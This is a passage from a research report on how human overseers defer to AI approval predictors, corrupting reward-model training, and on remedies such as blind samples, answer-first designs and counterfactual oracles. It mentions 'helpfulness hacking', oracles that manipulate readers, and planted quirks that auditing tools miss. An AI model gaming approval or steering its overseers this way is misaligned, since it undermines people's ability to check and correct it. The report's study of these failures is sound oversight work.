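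*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) runs three rounds in which simulated people repeat a language model's reports back to it, more often when the model is confident. Training the models to give less weight to repeated reports reduced the drift and later errors by 65% to 91%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups of only language models, whose past choices influence later ones without retraining. The paper leaves mixed groups of people and models to future work.

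Others involve real people but stop early or measure something else. Schroeder and colleagues measured how suggestions shift labels in a single round. Sühr and colleagues tested people with six models of different quality and extrapolated the later rounds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a reward model retrained over several rounds of human and AI labelling. Each round concentrates on examples like those the current model gets wrong or scores with low confidence. That process could correct errors quickly, but the project aimed to build a better reward model and did not measure whether annotators deferred.

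A direct test could use answers with known errors and two groups of raters, each with its own predictor. Only one group would see its predictor's forecasts before rating, and researchers would retrain both predictors after every batch. If that group's predictor kept making errors that the other predictor stopped making, seeing the forecasts would be the likely cause. After each round, researchers could also ask the group that saw forecasts to rate some answers without them, to learn whether the raters were only copying the forecasts or had begun to share the predictor's standard.

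## What is known about loops in systems now in use

Some companies may already train a model on their overseers' judgments, show the overseers the model's forecasts, and train the model again on what they then say. No researcher has published an experiment on this full loop. Public documents describe all three practices, but seldom in enough detail to tell whether one system combines them.

Training models on overseers' judgments is routine, since this is how every reward model based on human choices is made. Prolific, which recruits people to judge AI outputs, has also tried to predict which of two responses its raters would choose, and was wrong about a third of the time. Asking a language model to pick the preferred response, and giving it the individual rater's past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

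### How Skywork builds its training data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes step by step how one company, Skywork AI, makes labels for reward models. The company gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and trained its main reward models on 26 million of them.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, annotators checked some pairs by hand, and language models labelled others using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The company trained a reward model on the machine-made labels, tested it against the human-made labels, and used the results to choose the next pairs. For each human-labelled pair, the company fetched eight similar pairs for labelling if the reward model got it wrong, four if the model was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.

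This rule directs effort to pairs where the model's forecasts differ from people's judgments, which makes sense if people judge for themselves. If annotators copied the model's forecasts on hard pairs, the model would appear accurate and confident on those pairs, and the company would collect few similar ones.

The main text does not state whether annotators saw the reward model's forecasts. They did see other AI advice, including a guideline that a language model had written for judging each pair of answers. Annotators had to check and edit these guidelines, and the company barred them from leaving the decision entirely to a language model. But a guideline can sway a judgment as much as a reward model's score can. One answer in each pair was already marked as preferred in the original datasets. If the language model had access to that mark, its guidelines may have favoured that answer.

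The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. Skywork trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified labels, to stand in for human preferences. It kept a pair only if the existing label matched this model's prediction and either the language models' label or the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

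A filter like this works well when the labels and the model make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the existing labels and a reward model are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of the labels that match the model's forecasts are wrong. If the model makes the same mistake on half of the wrongly labelled pairs, 12.5% of the matching labels are wrong. Shared mistakes are likely when the model learned from people with the same habits as the labellers, and nobody would recheck those mistakes at this stage.

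The results suggest that Skywork's process did more than reproduce its annotators' opinions. On a test of whether reward models prefer objectively correct answers, the new 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.4%, compared with 62.5% for its predecessor of the same size. The annotators also added information that the models lacked, at least in the first round. In an experiment on that round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

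### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal written partly by X staff, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$:

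$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously this user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. For example, let $\mu$ be 0.4 and every $i_u$ be zero. If nine right-leaning users ($f_u = 1$) rate a note 0.9 and one left-leaning user ($f_u = -1$) rates it 0.3, the note's average rating is 0.84 but its helpfulness score is 0.2. A note that all ten users rate 0.7 has a lower average but a higher helpfulness score, 0.3.

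Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes while only people rate them. Developers would train a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, calculate the expected $i_n$ from those predictions, and train the note-writing model to raise it. The note-writing model would therefore be optimised against a predictor of approval. Raters would see the notes but not the forecasts, so they could not copy a predicted score.

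Raters could still be misled by a persuasive note. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Their formula offers some protection against notes that flatter one political side, but it doesn't protect against an error that both sides find convincing.

Two of Li and colleagues' ideas for further research could bring back the rest of the loop. One is to give raters AI tools for checking notes, perhaps with one AI arguing against a note and another defending it. They acknowledge that the tools could make the same errors as the AI writers. If developers also trained the tools on past ratings, their advice would come from a model of the raters. The other idea is to have software choose which notes raters see. That would create the problem found in predictive policing, where the model gets data only from the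 places it sends police.

Community Notes is under pressure to do something like this. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* says most notes never collect enough ratings for a verdict because volunteers cannot keep up. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) cites a May 2026 report that eight AI bots were writing half of all notes.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. They improved the writer's instructions by reading its output, and did not train it on ratings. They also asked it to look for sources across the political spectrum so that more people would accept the notes.

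Each draft also had to pass ClaimOpinion, a model used to catch opinionated phrasing. X lets developers submit a draft for evaluation before they publish it, and according to X's *Evaluate Community Notes*, they get back a single number. X's overview for developers does not describe the evaluation model's training data. If that data came from raters, a prediction of their approval already shapes notes on X, though it goes to the writer and not to the rater.

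X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI because AI writers must wait until enough users have flagged a post, so their notes arrived later. AI notes also had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring system pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21) than human notes (0.18).

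The reasons raters gave suggest that the AI notes' advantage lies in sourcing and tone, which a rater can see at a glance. Among ratings that were at least partly favourable, 58% credited AI notes with good sources, against 51% for human notes. Among those at least partly unfavourable, 15% called AI notes argumentative or biased, against 22% for human notes. But raters marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). Independent ratings of the websites confirmed that the AI's sources were somewhat better, but Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were accurate.

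Raters also said the note was not needed in 37% of their unfavourable or mixed ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke. A developer could fix this fault by training the AI writer on these ratings, because the raters had noticed it.

The table compares these systems with *RoboJudge*, the video judge described in the first section.

| System | Model learns from the overseers | Overseers see its forecasts | Advised judgments train it |
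|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Yes | Not stated, but they see other AI advice | Yes, for the "gold" model, after that other advice |
| *RoboJudge* | Yes | No, they see scores from other models | Yes, after advice from the other models |
| Community Notes, as Li and colleagues propose | Yes | No | No, it would learn from ratings made without forecasts |
| Li and Bakker's note writer | Not trained on ratings | No | No |

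### When the overseer is an auditor

Auditors and reviewers judge fewer items than raters do, and each judgment matters more. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article on research ethics committees, considers a model that sorts research proposals by how much review they need. The model uses observable stand-ins for ethical principles, and the committee's reviewers are meant to supply the judgment it lacks. The article argues that involving reviewers can increase the risk of misalignment, because they rely too much on the model and it learns to produce results they approve of.

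This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it needs to be judged against having no reviewer. If nothing else changes, a reviewer who copies the model is no worse than no reviewer. She adds risk if the committee relaxes its other checks because a person has signed off, or if her approvals are used as training data and counted as independent evidence.

How much an auditor would lose by deferring depends on how good the model's advice is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this for AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals and helped filter them before any person judged them. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two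 points above the other.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researcher preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues based that estimate on people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, so it excludes agreement produced by discussion. The figure is 83% when only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals are used.

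Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models Baig and colleagues tested all scored within the range that guessing could produce. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test puts both people and models at a disadvantage, since people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web.

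Suppose an auditor matches the experts on 77% of pairs and a model matches them on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she judges alone, their verdicts agree on 55% of pairs, and the shared verdict matches the experts on 83% of those. Where they disagree, her verdict is the better guess and matches the experts 69% of the time. If she copies the model, their verdicts always agree but match the experts on only 60% of pairs, and a developer comparing them has no disagreements to show which pairs need another look.

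The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. The instructions told both people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. On those 18, an auditor would usually have done better to choose the proposal that Fable 5 rejected.

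Training on the auditors' judgments might not fix this. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' past preferences, some models improved, but they often used shortcuts such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can get better at predicting an auditor this way without getting better at judging research.

The auditors' unaided judgments are also an unreliable standard. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, little better than chance. The 77% figure is for cases chosen because someone was sure about them. An auditor may have no settled view on an ordinary proposal, and would then have little reason to reject a forecast.

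### Independent assessors who use the developer's model

An assessor can be financially and managerially independent of a developer and still depend on its models. If she asks the developer's model which of its behaviours look risky and it misses one, her report may miss it too. Readers would then have documents from two organisations based on the same error.

One recent experiment shows how a tool can inherit a blind spot. MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model* (2026) describes work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. They built oracles from two models with planted fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but detected the other model's. The same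 pattern appeared with 20 models that each had a secret word.

The quirks were planted in research models, and no human auditor took part. But the result is a reason to ask which models an assessor's tools came from, as well as who pays her. A different company's model would help only if it didn't share the fault, and models trained on similar text and similar human ratings may share many faults.

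### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both automation bias and feedback loops in high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against the resulting feedback loops.

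Both articles are aimed at "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, not at the training of chatbots. The hospital models described earlier are therefore closer to what legislators had in mind than a rater scoring answers about tax. The wording of Article 15 also doesn't seem to cover a company that retrains a reward model internally before it releases anything.

Knowing that an AI can be wrong may be a weak safeguard, even where Article 14 applies. Google DeepMind's raters had on-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong, but its verdicts still misled them.

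The Act as adopted applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a provider must comply today depends on the final form of that amendment.

### What public records leave out

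To recognise a loop, an outside researcher would need to know what the overseer saw on her screen when she made a judgment, which model produced it, whose judgments that model had learned from, and whether her judgment was added to that model's next training set. Companies commonly publish the number of labels and the resulting benchmark scores, which don't provide any of this information.

Community Notes is unusually open, since X releases its ratings and scoring code. Even so, Li and Bakker could not tell in what order people had read the notes on a post. Someone who read the AI's note first may have used what she learned from it to judge the human one, which would have helped her if the AI's note was right and misled her if it was wrong. The data show only that she rated one note above the other.

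AI output can also reach raters through notes submitted by people. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes linked to Grok, X's own chatbot, and a smaller share linked to the news agency Reuters. The records do not show how many other writers used a chatbot without linking to it, or how many raters asked one for advice before rating. A company that shows its raters no forecasts may therefore still be collecting judgments made with a chatbot's advice, and would not be able to tell from its own logs.

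## Ways to keep human judgments independent, and how well they work

The surest way to stop overseers from copying a forecast is not to show it to them, but seeing forecasts often makes their judgments more accurate. Developers who want to keep showing forecasts can change what overseers see and when. They can also leave the display unchanged and either change which judgments the predictor learns from or measure how much overseers defer and correct for it.

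### Judging before seeing the model

One compromise is to ask for a judgment first and show the model's assessment afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the other three, people saw the suggestion only after answering alone, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

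The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time in the other three designs. Some would have chosen that ingredient anyway, so the deference weight $w$ was at most 0.64 in the first design and 0.48 in the others. A reduction of this size may not be enough to break the feedback loop. On an approve/reject screen with $w = 0.48$, a wrong "approve" still remains after retraining if more than 4% of overseers would approve the answer unaided.

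The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a forced pause. People rated the system as more complex with these designs, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

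In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of answering first, by itself, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after entering a provisional answer. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

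Answering first reduced agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, participants who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Because the AI was more accurate than either group, this independence did not raise overall accuracy.

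The experiment also lets us estimate deference from the jump at a cut-off, as described earlier. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding rose by 24 percentage points among those who saw flags from the start and by 11 points among those who answered first. In principle, each jump equals $w$. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, which is probably too few to explain an 11-point jump. Part of that jump may come from how the researchers fitted the curve, so the 13-point difference between the groups is a safer estimate of how much answering first reduced deference.

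Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which answering first improved predictions only slightly, and an earlier experiment of their own in which they detected no anchoring.

For retraining, the provisional answer matters more than the final one. A company that stores both can use the final, advised answer as its verdict and train the predictor on the provisional, unaided one. Collecting both took no extra time in the X-ray experiment, where both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The main risk is that a rater who knows a forecast is coming will enter a careless first answer, especially if the company pays her only for the final one.

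### Prompts, warnings and planted errors

Developers can also try to make people think harder about advice that is already on the screen. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to be asked how the result would change if one step were different, but that question did less to reduce over-reliance. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. A company therefore shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking raters which they prefer.

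A predicted approval score, such as 8, doesn't include a plan or assumptions that a rater could question. Developers could show raters evidence instead of the score, which helped new raters without measurable harm in Google DeepMind's comparison. But an approval predictor doesn't find evidence, so developers would need a tool that does.

Warning people to be sceptical of a model's suggestions is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts to label the topics in school improvement plans. The analysts labelled some plans unaided, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

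| Condition | Agreement with the model | Implied $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 55% | – |
| Suggestions | 73% | 0.41 |
| Suggestions and a warning | 71% | 0.37 |

The last column is this report's estimate, not a figure from Akter and colleagues. It is based on the assumption that unaided disagreement would have been the same on every set of plans. Under that assumption, a fall in disagreement from 45% to 27% means that people copied the model about four times in ten. By this estimate, the warning barely changed $w$. Analysts also worked fastest with the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 for suggestions alone, which does not suggest closer checking. But they did the plans with the warning last, so practice may explain their speed.

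In an earlier stage, pairs of analysts drew up lists of topics. The pair given suggestions with a warning had seven topics that overlapped the model's list, while the pair given suggestions without a warning had three. With only two people in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but it provides no evidence that warnings work.

Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Developers could similarly show raters an occasional forecast known to be wrong. If they planted 100 such forecasts among 10,000 items and raters followed 60 of them, they could estimate that raters follow roughly 50% to 70% of such errors. They would also need some raters to judge the same items without a forecast, for comparison.

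Planting errors works only on items with a known answer, and developers have to keep the resulting ratings out of the training data. The planted errors also need to resemble the predictor's real ones. Otherwise, a rater may learn to catch absurd scores but still accept a score of 8 for a fluent answer with a wrong date.

It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Most of the experiments described earlier used planted errors to measure deference, not to reduce it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, early errors did not make annotators noticeably more careful. Telling people each time they miss a planted error, as the airport software does, might work better than planting errors alone.

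### Replacing the overseer with an AI

AI judges also defer to earlier scores, so a company might not solve the problem of deference by using them instead of people, even though they don't get tired or rush. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it scored 4 or higher fell by 22 percentage points.

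The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on messages that people had checked for compliance with a company's rules. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. A warning to disregard the earlier label prevented the drop on this task. The warning didn't help on the one text where they tried it with numerical scores. The score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Telling the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the previous score.

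*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested newer models as security auditors. Each model read a piece of code, along with notes from an automatic analysis program, and decided whether the code contained a vulnerability. Some notes were false assurances, which listed a safety check that the code lacked, and others were false alarms, which listed an existing check as missing.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. In a replication with seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model set-ups in the study, and sometimes improved it. Models usually looked for a check they were told was missing and found it, but often moved on to something else when told the check was there. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of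 the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it had accepted false assurances mainly because it didn't check them.

An overseer would take a predicted 8 for the answer about the tax deadline as reassurance and a predicted 3 as a warning. If people respond as these models did, a predictor's overratings will go uncorrected much longer than its underratings. Developers who plant errors in the predicted scores should therefore include plenty of undeserved high ones.

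Liu and Gao also tried several of the remedies people have tried on human overseers:

- Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of code. On new code the gain was from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.
- Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes raised accuracy by only 5 points.
- Checking every claim in a separate step, then showing the auditor which claims the code contradicted, raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in a test planned in advance. For a second model the rise was from 78% to 84%, again possibly chance. This method doubles the number of calls to the model.

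An AI judge that replaces a person can therefore still defer to the forecast, but its deference is easier to control. Developers can run the AI judge on an item without the forecast, then run it again with the forecast and no memory of its earlier answer, whereas a person can't forget a score she has seen. But an AI judge trained on the same kinds of human ratings as the predictor may share the predictor's errors even when it sees no forecast, and its verdicts are no longer evidence of what people think.

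### Keeping advised judgments out of the training data

A company that keeps showing forecasts to raters can still protect the predictor by choosing which ratings to train it on. To do that, it needs to record with each rating whether the rater saw a forecast, what the forecast was and which version of the model produced it. This takes little more than a few extra columns in a database, but nobody can reconstruct the information later.

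With such records, developers who know $w$ could work back from advised ratings to unaided ones, as in the earlier estimate from two retrainings. Suppose half of overseers would approve an answer unaided, the screen shows "approve", and $w$ is 0.8, so that 90% approve. Because most of these ratings copy the advice, developers would need nine times as many of them to estimate the 50% as precisely as they could from unaided ratings. They would also need an accurate $w$. If $w$ were actually 0.85, 92.5% would approve, and developers who assumed 0.8 would estimate unaided approval at 62.5% instead of 50%.

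Training the predictor only on unaided judgments avoids both problems. Raters can still see forecasts on most items, and the company can still use the resulting ratings as its verdicts, but the forecasts no longer affect the next predictor's training data. In the linear model of the loop, this sets $w$ to zero.

Mixing a few unaided judgments into a large pool of advised ones helps much less. If 5% of the ratings are unaided and $w$ is 0.8 on the rest, the effective weight is $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, so an error shrinks by 24% in each round instead of 20%. If raters copy every forecast they see, the error shrinks only because of the unaided 5%, and it takes about 14 rounds to halve. Training on the unaided 5% alone would remove the error in one round, apart from sampling error.

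That sampling error is the main drawback. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a predictor trained on a twentieth of the data would have about 4.5 times as much. Whether to accept this depends on how much people defer. Discarding advised ratings is wasteful if $w$ is 0.2, because they still contain a good deal of independent judgment, but much less so if $w$ is 0.95, because they contain very little. Discarding only the suspect ratings would keep more data, but it may work less well. In Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation, dropping every newly flagged patient worked better than a more selective rule.

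Another arrangement uses two groups of people. One group never sees forecasts, and only its ratings train the predictor. The other sees the forecasts and makes the company's decisions. This also prevents the first group from gradually adopting the predictor's standard, which can happen to raters who see forecasts on all but a few items.

If one group's ratings train the model and a second group uses its forecasts, the company has to pay for two workforces. The forecasts also reflect the first group's standards, so an auditor may get little from a prediction of what online raters would say. The separation can also break down, for example if a team short of data trains the model on the second group's ratings. The design is sensible, but no experiment appears to have compared it with using a single group.

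### Predicting what people would say if they saw nothing

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke (2017), proposes a similar rule for a much more dangerous system. An *oracle*, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions, but a very capable one might still choose answers that manipulate its readers. Their *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

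Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that the system hides the answer from everyone. If so, an automatic process waits for the true outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer $o$ stays hidden and 0 if people see it, $F$ is the true outcome, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. Since hidden answers can't affect their readers, the oracle gains nothing by swaying them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

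For an approval predictor, that means predicting the overseer's unaided judgment. Developers would hide its forecasts from the overseer on a random selection of items, collect the overseer's ratings of those items, and train the predictor only on those ratings. This would remove the reward for steering described earlier.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the drawback with an oracle, a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a fixed profit. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 10 earns 13 after a forecast of 10. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its public forecasts stayed wrong.

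The difference between unaided and advised ratings matters less when overseers average a forecast with their own view. If an overseer would give a 5 unaided and the predictor correctly forecasts that, the advised rating is also 5. The two do differ if the screen shows a verdict. When 60% of overseers would approve an answer unaided, showing them a correct "approve" verdict raises that share, so a forecast of unaided approval will look too low compared with the observed rate.

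*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an essay for AI safety researchers, translates the idea into ordinary machine learning. People may see the question but not the system's answer when they produce the training label. The system should randomly choose which items to label, and only after it has made its prediction. If the predictor can't tell which items will become training data, it can't behave well on those and badly on the others. According to the essay, the predictor may still perform badly while it adapts to new kinds of question, and training may still produce a model that pursues a goal other than accuracy on the current item.

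Hiding one model's answer is not enough if people can see another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Similarly, a rater who can't see the company's forecast but consults a chatbot is not judging unaided.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so the system doesn't have to withhold real answers from anyone. But an approval predictor built this way would still have to learn how people judge unaided, and it could do so reliably only from real blind judgments.

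### Auditing the predictor with a blind sample

A company that is unwilling to change its screens or its training data can still withhold the forecast on a random *blind sample* of items to find out how much people defer.

Suppose a company has 10,000 answers, and its predictor approves 88% of them. The company picks 500 at random and has people judge them without seeing the predictor's verdicts. The predictor approves 50 that people reject (10% of the sample) and rejects 10 that people approve (2%). Its approval rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected rate is 80%.

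This is an example of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, the estimate is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j)}_{\text{average prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)}_{\text{average correction}} = 0.88 - 0.08 = 0.80$$

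Here $f$ is the predictor's verdict (1 for "approve", 0 for "reject") and $y$ is the blind human verdict. There are $N = 10{,}000$ predictions and $n = 500$ blind judgments.

The margin of error comes mainly from the correction. The correction equals $+1$ on 2% of blind items, $-1$ on 10% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is $0.12 - 0.08^2 = 0.1136$. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 83%.

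The method requires no assumptions about how the predictor works, so the interval remains valid even if years of copied ratings have distorted the predictor. But its validity does depend on how the company collects the sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the blind items must come from the same population as the rest, and that the predictor must not have learned from them. A company breaks the first condition if it lets raters choose which items to judge blind, or if it sends people only the items on which the model is unsure.

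If the company also wants to train on its blind judgments, it can use the variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses one small set of labels for both training and estimation. Zrnic and Candès found that this gave more precise estimates than reserving part of the set for training.

Most of the benefit in the example comes from the blind judgments, not from the formula. The 500 judgments alone would give an estimate of 80%, with a margin of plus or minus 3.5 points. Adding the predictions narrows the margin to 3 points, about what the company would get from 670 blind judgments alone. With a worse predictor, the formula can make the estimate less precise. If the predictor wrongly approved 10% of items and wrongly rejected another 10%, the margin would widen to 4 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting the formula to the quality of the predictions.

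The blind sample also gives an estimate of deference. People disagreed with the predictor on 12% of the blind items. Suppose that on the other 9,500, where they saw its verdict, they disagreed on only 2.4%. Then

$$w = 1 - \frac{2.4}{12} = 0.8$$

With 500 blind items, the true value probably lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. This estimate, unlike the one from two successive retrainings, works even if the forecasts don't change between rounds.

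Without the blind sample, the company would see people agreeing with the predictor 97.6% of the time and approving 86.4% of answers. It would have little reason to suspect that the same people would approve only 80% if they judged without seeing its predictions.

Deference can be higher on hard items than the overall $w$ suggests, and a blind sample may contain too few hard items to detect this. If 50 of the 500 blind items are hard and people disagree with the predictor on 40% of those, the margin of error is about 14 points. The company can blind a larger share of the hard items and give each of them less weight in the overall average. This takes more effort, but the effort goes to the items where visible disagreement is least informative.

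### When raters have absorbed the model's standard

Hiding the forecast on one item in a blind sample doesn't undo the effect of the thousands of forecasts a rater has already seen. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people's answers drifted toward the AI's bias even when they answered before seeing the AI's response. A blind sample from the same people would have contained that bias too.

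In the worked audit, suppose that months of exposure have led raters to adopt half of the predictor's errors. Judging blind, they now catch wrongful approvals amounting to only 5% of the whole sample and wrongful rejections amounting to 1%. The corrected approval rate becomes 84%. Its margin of error narrows to about 2 points because the raters disagree with the predictor less often, and the interval no longer includes the 80% that they would originally have approved.

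The estimate of $w$ would not show the problem. If raters still copy the forecast on screen four times in five, their disagreement with it falls to 1.2%, and the estimate is still 0.8. To the company, the predictor would appear to have halved its errors.

A developer could recruit new raters for the blind sample, but they would have less experience than the existing raters as well as less exposure to the model. Raters' unaided accuracy rose between rounds of Google DeepMind's study, so if new and existing raters disagreed, it might only be because the existing raters had become better at the job.

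For a better comparison, the company could keep a randomly chosen group of raters from seeing forecasts for months. These raters gain the same practice as their colleagues, so if the two groups later differ on items rated without forecasts, exposure to the forecasts is the likely reason. The company could also ask experienced raters to judge again, without forecasts, items they rated before the predictor existed. If their answers have moved toward forecasts known to be wrong, better judgment can't explain the change. Either check costs more than an ordinary blind sample, and neither helps if raters are absorbing a similar standard from chatbots they use at home.

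### When unaided judgments are worse

A serious objection to keeping judgments independent is that people may judge hard tasks worse without help. A company that trains or audits its predictor on their unaided judgments could then push it toward their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, the least experienced radiologists missed aneurysms on their own that they found with software.

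A rater can record a judgment before seeing the model's prediction of it, then see the prediction and revise her answer. The company uses the revised answer as its verdict and keeps the first as a measurement of her independent judgment. If it does this on 5% of items, any loss from people sticking too firmly to their first answers affects only those items.

In the meal experiment, people without the AI picked the right ingredient less often overall than people with it. But on the meals that the AI got wrong, people without it were right 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. A developer looking for the AI's mistakes would therefore learn far more from the people who judged without it.

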